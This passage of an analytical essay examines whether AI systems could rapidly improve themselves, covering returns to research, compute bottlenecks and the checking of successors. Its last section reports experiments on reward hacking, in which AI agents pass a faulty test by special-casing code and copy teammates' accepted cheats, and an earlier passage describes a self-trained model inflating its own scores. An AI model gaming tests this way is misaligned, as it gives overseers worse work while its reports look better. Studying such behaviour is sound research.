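- growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

Everything on the right is constant except *A*. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If they are equal, growth is exponential. The condition for acceleration is therefore:

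- *r* = λ ÷ β > 1

The ratio *r* is the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Ord and some others instead use *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ, so an "*r* of 1.2" can mean different things in different papers.

One of the model's strong assumptions is that labour is the only input that matters, although research also needs compute for experiments. The model describes what Ord calls an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, not an explosion in intelligence. He regards it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. But acceleration in this model does not show that AI would rise far above human level, because a great deal of average work may never produce a breakthrough,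 as Chiang's sped-up programmer illustrates.

### Both sides of the threshold

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, so a small difference between λ and β eventually has a large effect on progress.

| | Speeding up | Steady | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *r* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times | The same | 1.07 times |
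| Tenth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 90 months | 120 months | 167 months |
| First twenty doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 134 months | 240 months | 502 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. In the first, doubling the number of AI researchers raises their output by a factor of about 1.52, while the difficulty of finding ideas rises by a factor of about 1.41, so output grows slightly faster than difficulty. In the last column, output rises by a factor of about 1.41 and difficulty by about 1.52, so difficulty grows slightly faster.

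The difference would be hard to see at first. Five doublings take about 52 months in the first column and 69 in the last, and someone with imperfect measurements might not be able to tell partway through which case they were in. The ratio of λ to β also doesn't determine how sharp the acceleration is. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.05, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be less than 1 per cent shorter than the last.

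Taken literally, the first column reaches infinite efficiency after about 179 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation might describe a long stretch of progress well and then fail as efficiency approached some limit. He also shows that efficiency can grow faster than exponentially and still be finite at any given date, for example if each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In practice, improvements arrive in separate steps, so efficiency could become infinite only if the generation time shrank to zero.

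How fast the process starts can matter as much as whether it speeds up. Eth and Davidson consider a case with an *r* of 0.7, no duplicated work and a first doubling that takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. The accelerating process in the table takes more than four years to achieve the same gain.

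This makes Thorstad's argument matter less in practice, because self-improvement could fall short of an explosion and still change AI systems faster than developers can test them. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a partial reply to philosophers' criticism, takes a similar view. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that are important for safety.

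### What other industries show

Work by Bloom and his colleagues is strong evidence that β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues take it to mean that steady progress requires ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and they interpret studies of software the same way. Without more researchers or help from AI, progress would slow.

To find out whether *r* is above 1, we also need to know how much progress the extra effort bought. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation for the growth rate, *L*^λ and *A*^β must then rise in step, which means that:

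- *r* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *L*

Research effort on computer chips rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times. That gives an *r* of about 5 (21.5 divided by 4.2). Thorstad's main example of research getting harder is therefore also an example of returns far above the threshold. Eth and Davidson report similarly high earlier estimates by Davidson, of about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

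These figures are probably too high. Eth and Davidson note that chips also became cheaper because factories gained experience and grew larger, and the calculation counts those gains as results of research. Much of the extra spending also went on more expensive experiments rather than more researchers. A high *r* is also not enough to make an industry's progress accelerate. Chips improved at a fairly steady rate because people did the research, and better chips did not automatically produce more researchers. Acceleration requires the product of the research to do the next round of research, as in *L* = *C* × *A*.

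It is well documented that ideas are getting harder to find, but this doesn't refute the fifth premise. To refute it, a sceptic would have to show that the difficulty is growing faster than the research workforce would.

### Estimates for software

The figures for chips cannot settle the matter for AI software, which has its own λ and β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare methods for estimating such numbers and try them out on cases that include software. All three were working at Epoch AI at the time, and Eth and Davidson collect Epoch's central estimates of *r* for five kinds of software:

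| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Programs that find values satisfying a logical formula | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a common method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, because it uses the same general methods as today's leading AI models. The central estimate of 1.4 suggests acceleration, but the range runs from 0.8, at which progress would slow down, to 2.4, at which it would accelerate sharply. There is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below this range and a 5 per cent chance that it is above it.

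They also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of about 4. They advise particular caution with this figure because most programmers do not invent algorithms.

Their overall best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4, which would make acceleration more likely than not. They reach the upper part of this range by adjusting for two things that the computer vision estimates leave out. Developers also improve a model after its main training, for instance by giving it better tools, which might double *r*. New abilities that do not show up as lower costs might double it again. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, but their size is largely guesswork. Without them,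 the evidence closest to modern AI gives central estimates of 1.4 and 1.6 and does not rule out values below 1.

The measurements behind these estimates are also poor. For computer vision, Epoch measured research effort by counting how many different people had published papers on the subject. A newcomer who contributed to one paper counted as much as a leading researcher, and employees of companies that published nothing were not counted. The true *r* is lower than the estimate if research effort grew faster than the number of authors, and higher if it grew more slowly.

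Another problem is that Epoch measured how efficiently developers could train a model, while the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs. This may not matter much. OpenAI found that in image recognition, the compute needed for training halved about every 16 months, and the compute needed to run the finished system halved about every 15. Nobody has shown that the two rates will stay so close once AI systems do the research. All these estimates also come from years in which researchers had more and more compute for experiments, so some of the progress may be due to the extra compute.

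Language models matter most here, and the figures for them are no clearer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler calculation. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and compute for experiments, both triple each year. That puts *r* at about 1, the threshold.

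Changing the first of these assumptions shows how little that number can bear. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast efficiency grows. If research effort does triple each year, they imply the following:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Main training of the largest models | 0.8 |
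| 3 times | Main training of models in general | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole process of making a model | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole process of making a model, by a later estimate | 2.1 |

The two estimates for the whole process are probably more relevant, and both put *r* above 1. But they differ by a factor of almost three, and the estimate of research effort is just as uncertain. Past growth also came from the work of human researchers. AI researchers might duplicate less work than people because they can share what they learn more easily. Or they might duplicate more, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Either would change λ, and therefore *r*.

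Whatever *r* is now, it cannot stay above 1 forever. There must be some best possible software for a fixed set of chips, and as developers approach it, further research improves the software less and less until *r* reaches zero. Eth and Davidson point out that timing therefore matters. If AI systems take over the research soon, while many of the easier improvements remain, *r* is more likely to be above 1 when they start than if people first spend decades making those improvements.

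## What AI research needs besides intelligence

Most of those estimates of *r* rely on a growth model whose only input is research labour. The third premise of the everyday claim is that research work is enough to produce a better system. This holds only if AI researchers can also get compute, data and approval for the expensive steps, or manage with less of them.

### The other inputs

| Input | What it contributes | How cleverness can economise on it |
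|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Shows which changes to the recipe work | Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper tests |
| Compute for training | Turns the recipe into a successor | Better recipes need less of it for a given ability |
| Data from the world | Gives the model something to learn | Better filtering, and practice problems that models make up |
| Chips and power | Supply all the compute, including what AI researchers run on | Better chip designs, with little effect on building times |
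| Human judgement | Chooses aims and checks results | Better models can take over more of it |
| Permission | Releases money, land and electricity | Hardly at all |

Like OpenAI, two much smaller Chinese companies spend only a small part of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, and models the companies never released. A laboratory that knew in advance which ideas would work could avoid most of this spending, so greater intelligence could save a lot of compute.

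Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and small tests can mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

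Training the successor takes time as well as chips. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Epoch AI also points out that a company that learned a rival's methods the day they came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own version. A training method that is twice as efficient could halve that time, though a developer may prefer to use the saving to train a more capable model.

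Data is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the text that models first learn from seems to give a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design the practice tasks used later in training. Such tasks help little with questions whose answers no computer can check, such as how a drug affects people who take it for decades. AI might therefore get rapidly better at improving algorithms while its other abilities lag behind, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "narrow" acceleration.

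Chips and power come from outside the laboratory, so AI researchers have little control over them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Better AI is more likely to replace human judgement than any other research input, but running more copies of a model with poor judgement does not produce good judgement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) represents possible improvements as apples on a tree. AI agents pick the low ones quickly and easily but cannot reach the rest. If agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples, the other 40 per cent will stay on the tree however many agents there are.

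Cunningham and Shetty cite a public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, which had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human idea, a training method called Muon, saved 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. The comparison dates from spring 2026, and each new generation of models should do better. Cunningham and Shetty expect the main stage of training to be among the hardest parts for AI systems to improve, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Good judgement about which changes to test is therefore more valuable when compute is scarce.

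### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days. The other 10 days of work are unchanged, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9 times faster. In general:

- overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left unchanged + share automated ÷ speed-up of that share)
- here, 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100) = 9.2

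If the automated part took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 10. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Making the AI faster soon adds almost nothing, so further gains have to come from automating more of the work. With 99 per cent automated, the same AI would speed up the project about 50 times, and the limit would be 100 times.

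Anthropic ran into this problem as its model Claude wrote more of the company's code and human code review became the new bottleneck. The company has since added an automatic reviewer. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, so it can reduce the human reviewers' work but not yet replace them.

The calculation assumes that the remaining 10 days can't change. That is about right if the days are spent waiting for a training run, since extra people wouldn't speed it up. It is too strict if they are spent on human decisions, because the company can move people onto those from the work that AI has taken over.

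### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, which means that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1. If σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

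The usual formula, with equal weight on compute *K* and labour *L*, is:

- research effort = [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Set both inputs to 1, so that research effort is also 1. Then hold compute fixed and let the number of AI researchers grow without limit. If σ is below 1, research effort never passes 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives the following limits:

| σ | Most that unlimited researchers could speed up research |
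|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make it only about five times faster, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from across the economy imply limits of roughly 2 to 100 times, and considers a limit below 10 implausible for AI. It points out that the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold in the studies behind these estimates, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more factory workers, which is poor evidence about the effect of making researchers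 cleverer.

Those are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't establish a better one. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, and it thinks the exact value would matter little in the early stages. But the difference isn't trivial even there, since with a thousand times as much labour, the formula gives a speed-up of about 10 if σ is 0.83 and about 32 if σ is 1.

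The same idea applies between research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all and AI can do 90 per cent of them, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. With the paper's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, because doing more of the automated tasks partly makes up for doing less of the others.

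That limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress can therefore accelerate even if people always do some of the work, provided that their share shrinks and AI labour becomes cheaper fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether compute would limit progress.

### Four laboratories, two answers

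Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ between compute and labour in AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

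- ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The logarithms turn the relationship into one between percentage changes, so σ is the slope of the line.

In the simplest version, researchers need compute, but the size of their experiments doesn't matter. Compute became far cheaper over the decade, and the companies responded by using so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. That pattern implies that compute and researchers are substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

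The alternative version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models. It therefore counts the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to:

- research compute ÷ compute used to train the company's models

Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment at that scale then costs ten times as much. Near-frontier experiments did become more expensive relative to researchers. If companies could easily have replaced experiments with thought, they would have spent a smaller share of their money on experiments. The share rose instead, which implies that experiments and thought are complements. The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

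The two answers lead to opposite conclusions about self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition, that *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research. If that weight is a third, roughly the share of salaries in the cost of training models, *r* would have to be above 3, and most estimates for AI software are lower.

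The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu later estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for everything other than final training runs as for the runs themselves. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements.

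Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to prefer the version with large experiments. If only total compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. I would not put much weight on this test, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the size of training runs appears on both sides of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

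### Can better researchers manage with less compute?

Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they can. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Including estimates for innovations they did not test, the total savings were less than a hundredfold.

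Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The biggest innovation was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the models improved, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. A laboratory that tested only tiny models would have found that the transformer was better but badly underestimated its advantage. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed supply of chips, some of their best ideas might also need more compute than they had.

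Small experiments can still reveal a trend. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet by comparing several sizes they could see that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. But extrapolating from small models takes care. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used relatively small models to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, and they got the balance wrong, which DeepMind corrected two years later. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different methods, and nobody knows how good those would be.

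Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they suggest that better researchers can speed up progress a great deal with the same compute.

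Forethought's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the bottleneck disappears. The reply fails if useful experiments must scale with the best models. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the same chips produce a more capable best model, and an experiment close to that model's size takes as much compute as before.

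Forethought answers that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer such near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is fairly good evidence that developers don't need a fixed number of very large experiments. It is weaker evidence that they could manage without more compute, because their total compute rose enormously over the same years.

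### Benthall's case for data and hardware

A decade before the current debate, Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that hardware and data would limit a self-improving system much more than its algorithms would. He treated prediction as an essential part of intelligence and described an ideal predictor by Bayes' rule:

- P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*D*)

The left side is the probability of a hypothesis *H* once the system has seen data *D*. P(*H*) is the prior, how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand. Such a system could predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. Its calculations can be at most perfectly accurate, and the hardware limits their speed. The prior is by definition whatever the system believes before it learns anything, so the system has no intelligent way to improve it. That leaves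 better data and faster hardware, which the system has to get from the outside world.

The argument has held up in one respect, since developers have spent vast sums on chips and data, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale. But a limit on algorithms matters only if it is close, and Benthall gave no reason to think it was. Together, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested made even small models about eight times as efficient.

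Benthall's point about priors has held up less well. The structure of a model works somewhat like a prior, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A model may be unable to improve its own prior by thought alone, but a developer can train several structures on the same data and keep the best. An AI doing research could do the same for its successor. Data has also proved less dependent on the outside world than he assumed. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go without human games.

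### When revenue buys compute

Most of this debate assumes a fixed supply of chips, but the everyday claim doesn't require that. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening within individual companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic has been securing more compute as demand for its models grows.

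The strength of this loop depends on two elasticities. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent rise in capability increases revenue by 2 per cent, that the company spends this on 2 per cent more training compute, and that each extra 1 per cent of compute raises capability by 0.4 per cent. The initial 1 per cent rise in capability then leads to a further 0.8 per cent rise. A loop that adds less than 1 per cent for each initial 1 per cent can't sustain acceleration on its own. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, however, the strengths of the separate loops add up, so a software loop that added more than 0.2 per cent would bring the total above 1 per cent.

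Turning money into compute is slow because companies have to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues also note that investors, rather than customers, still fund much of AI companies' spending, so the loop depends partly on investors' confidence. The loop also can't continue at its present rate for long. If OpenAI's compute budget tripled every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030, around an eighth of current annual US GDP.

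### Which inputs slow the process and which could stop it

If each new generation needs about the same amount of an input, that input slows self-improvement but doesn't stop it. If every successor takes three months to train, there can be at most four generations a year, however brilliant the researchers are. Ability could still grow by a steady percentage each year indefinitely. That rate would rise only if training runs became shorter or produced larger percentage gains. Human review similarly limits the pace, though a company in a hurry can cut it short.

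A fixed supply of compute for experiments could end the acceleration without stopping progress. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency eventually takes longer than the last. A lack of data could have a similar effect on some abilities but not others.

Training compute and permission are different, because an AI can't produce a successor at all without them. A government could forbid large training runs, or a company could decline to pay for one. Cunningham and colleagues think that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration "in its tracks" even if it were technically possible. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A laboratory that stopped alone would mostly change who was in front. A joint pause would be hard to verify because, as Anthropic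 points out, training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

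## Whether a system can tell that its successor is better, and would want one

Even with plenty of chips and permission to use them, a laboratory has to decide which new versions to keep. The everyday claim assumes that each successor is better at AI research than the system that made it (the fourth premise), and that people or the AI system can recognise improvements, want them and keep them (the sixth). If the choice between versions is no better than chance, ability will drift up and down instead of rising.

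### Why the test has to come from outside

An improver's blind spots affect its judgment as well as its work, so the simplest test, having it judge which version is better, is unreliable. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A system that trains on its own judgments can even give itself higher scores while getting worse.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answered each problem 32 times, and training rewarded every attempt that matched the most common answer. This is a reasonable way to start, because an answer that a model reaches repeatedly is more likely to be right. On two of three sets of problems, the method did about as well as training with the real answers. On the third, the model's accuracy on separate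 test problems rose for the first 400 to 600 steps of training, then collapsed just as the scores it gave itself shot up. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which guaranteed that its attempts would agree.

Stopping early avoids the collapse, but someone needs a few problems with known answers to tell when to stop. The outside check can be a person, a computer program, an experiment or another model, so long as the improver can't raise the score merely by changing its mind. Liu and colleagues similarly report in their survey that models can make their work worse when they try to correct it unaided, but that reliable information about where the errors are can help.

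Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change to a program is an improvement. A laboratory doesn't need such a procedure, since it only has to recognise enough of the improvements to keep going.

### Games and open-ended work

The rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go gave DeepMind's program AlphaZero an almost perfect outside check, because they determined who had won each game. AlphaZero began with random play, knowing only the rules, and trained on the results of games against itself. Its opponent grew stronger as it did, but the result of each game stayed just as clear. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours and beat a world-champion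 program in each. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had an explicit test for successors, in which a new version took over only if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe the program's style of play as "unconventional". Human experts might have rated some of its moves poorly, but their opinion had no effect on the score. A check that doesn't depend on human opinion can therefore guide a system to a level well above that of the people who set it up.

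A computer can check some results of AI research, such as whether a routine runs faster and still gives correct answers. But no rule settles whether a hypothesis is worth testing. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of attempts to train language models by self-play, found that most of the work is in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *SPADE* (2026) describes one such system, R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. R-Zero rewards the first copy for problems on which the second copy gives conflicting answers, so it relies on the model's own answers as a guide. Its gains levelled off after a few rounds.

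The fourth premise is especially hard to test, because the most direct way to find out whether a successor is a better researcher is to let it do research and see how good the next system is. That takes a generation, and one result could be luck. Weco's inconclusive ignition test of AIDE² was a small version of this experiment. A laboratory in a hurry will use quicker tests that measure research ability less directly.

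### Checking and producing

Self-improvement would be easier if systems could recognise better work than they can produce, as a person can enjoy a novel they couldn't have written. One general reason to expect this is that producing an answer means searching a vast number of possibilities, while checking an answer means looking at only one, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains. Anyone with a reliable check can also produce answers slowly by proposing them until one passes. If the check is only a rough judgement of quality, choosing the highest-rated answer improves results on average but doesn't guarantee a good one.

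Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far language models have this advantage. Each model answered every question 128 times, graded its own answers and threw out those with low grades. The measure was:

- gap = accuracy of the answers it kept − accuracy of all its answers

If the answers a model keeps are right more often than its answers overall, it can learn something by training on the ones it kept. On small Sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion parameters got 9 per cent of all its answers right, but 26 per cent of those it kept. Three smaller models from the same family gained almost nothing from selecting answers, although checking a Sudoku is easy in principle. On trivia questions, the difference was below one percentage point for every size of model.

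Song and colleagues then trained models on the answers that had been kept, and repeated the process. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in both large and small models. The models' answers also became less varied, and a large batch of attempts became less likely to contain a correct one. The gap, relative to the room left for improvement, tended to grow with training compute. These models are now old, so current ones may improve more before they stall.

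The most important result for a chain of successors came from using one model to check another. A stronger checker increased the gap, but with the same checker, a stronger producer reduced it because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A system judging its successor has the same difficulty, since it is the weaker of the two. The successor could check its own work instead, but that brings back the problem of relying on its own opinion.

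The result on trivia may be too pessimistic. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight small models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and in most cases further training closed the gap. So the gap may exist only for facts that a model has partly learned. After training on changed versions of the facts, the models gave the new answers when asked but also accepted the old ones as correct, so a checker with the same fault could approve out-of-date work.

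### Training on a model's own output

A related problem arises when models learn from text that earlier models generated. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. The later models were worse at predicting real text and produced some text that the original would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse.

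When each model learns only from text generated by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose one passage in every 1,000 mentions an unusual kind of church tower. If a model reproduces that frequency perfectly and generates 1,000 passages, the chance that none of them mentions the tower is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The next model and its successors then have no way to learn that this kind of tower exists. Each generation loses a few more rare things in this way.

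A fairly simple remedy is to keep the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of it in each round, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of small models on children's stories. Errors rose when each generated dataset replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when it was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. The paper explains the difference with a simple mathematical model in which replacing the data adds the same amount of error in every round, so the total grows without limit. Keeping the data adds error in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first amount. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to mix in fresh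 real data.

Developers can easily keep their old data, so model collapse is a weak objection to self-improvement. But a system that avoids getting worse isn't necessarily getting better. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an outside checker can help a model improve by training on its own output. They trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits. It then generated new digits, a checker discarded the bad ones, and the model trained on the rest. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the checker, its digits became much worse.

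Yi and colleagues also showed mathematically, for a simple kind of model, that the process eventually settles on what the checker treats as correct, including its mistakes. Early gains therefore level off, and can reverse, unless the checker is completely reliable. A fixed model used as the checker can provide only a limited amount of information. Experiments are more useful in this respect, because each one can reveal something that neither system knew.

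### When the score rises and the work gets worse

A system can also pass automatic tests by cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 AI agents, on how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent that made the faulty test pass, for example by adding a line that gave the wrong answer for that one input, counted as cheating and got a higher score for worse code.

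In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the tests had accepted it. What an agent saw there had an enormous effect:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7 per cent |
| Only honest work | 4 per cent |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94 per cent |
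| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 per cent |

In the first round of the team experiment, 33 per cent of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and whose instructions did not include it.

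The cheating could also carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had first seen an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when these networks went on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

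These experiments show how easily cheating spreads once it starts, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would start in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every problem had a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. The model also matters a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

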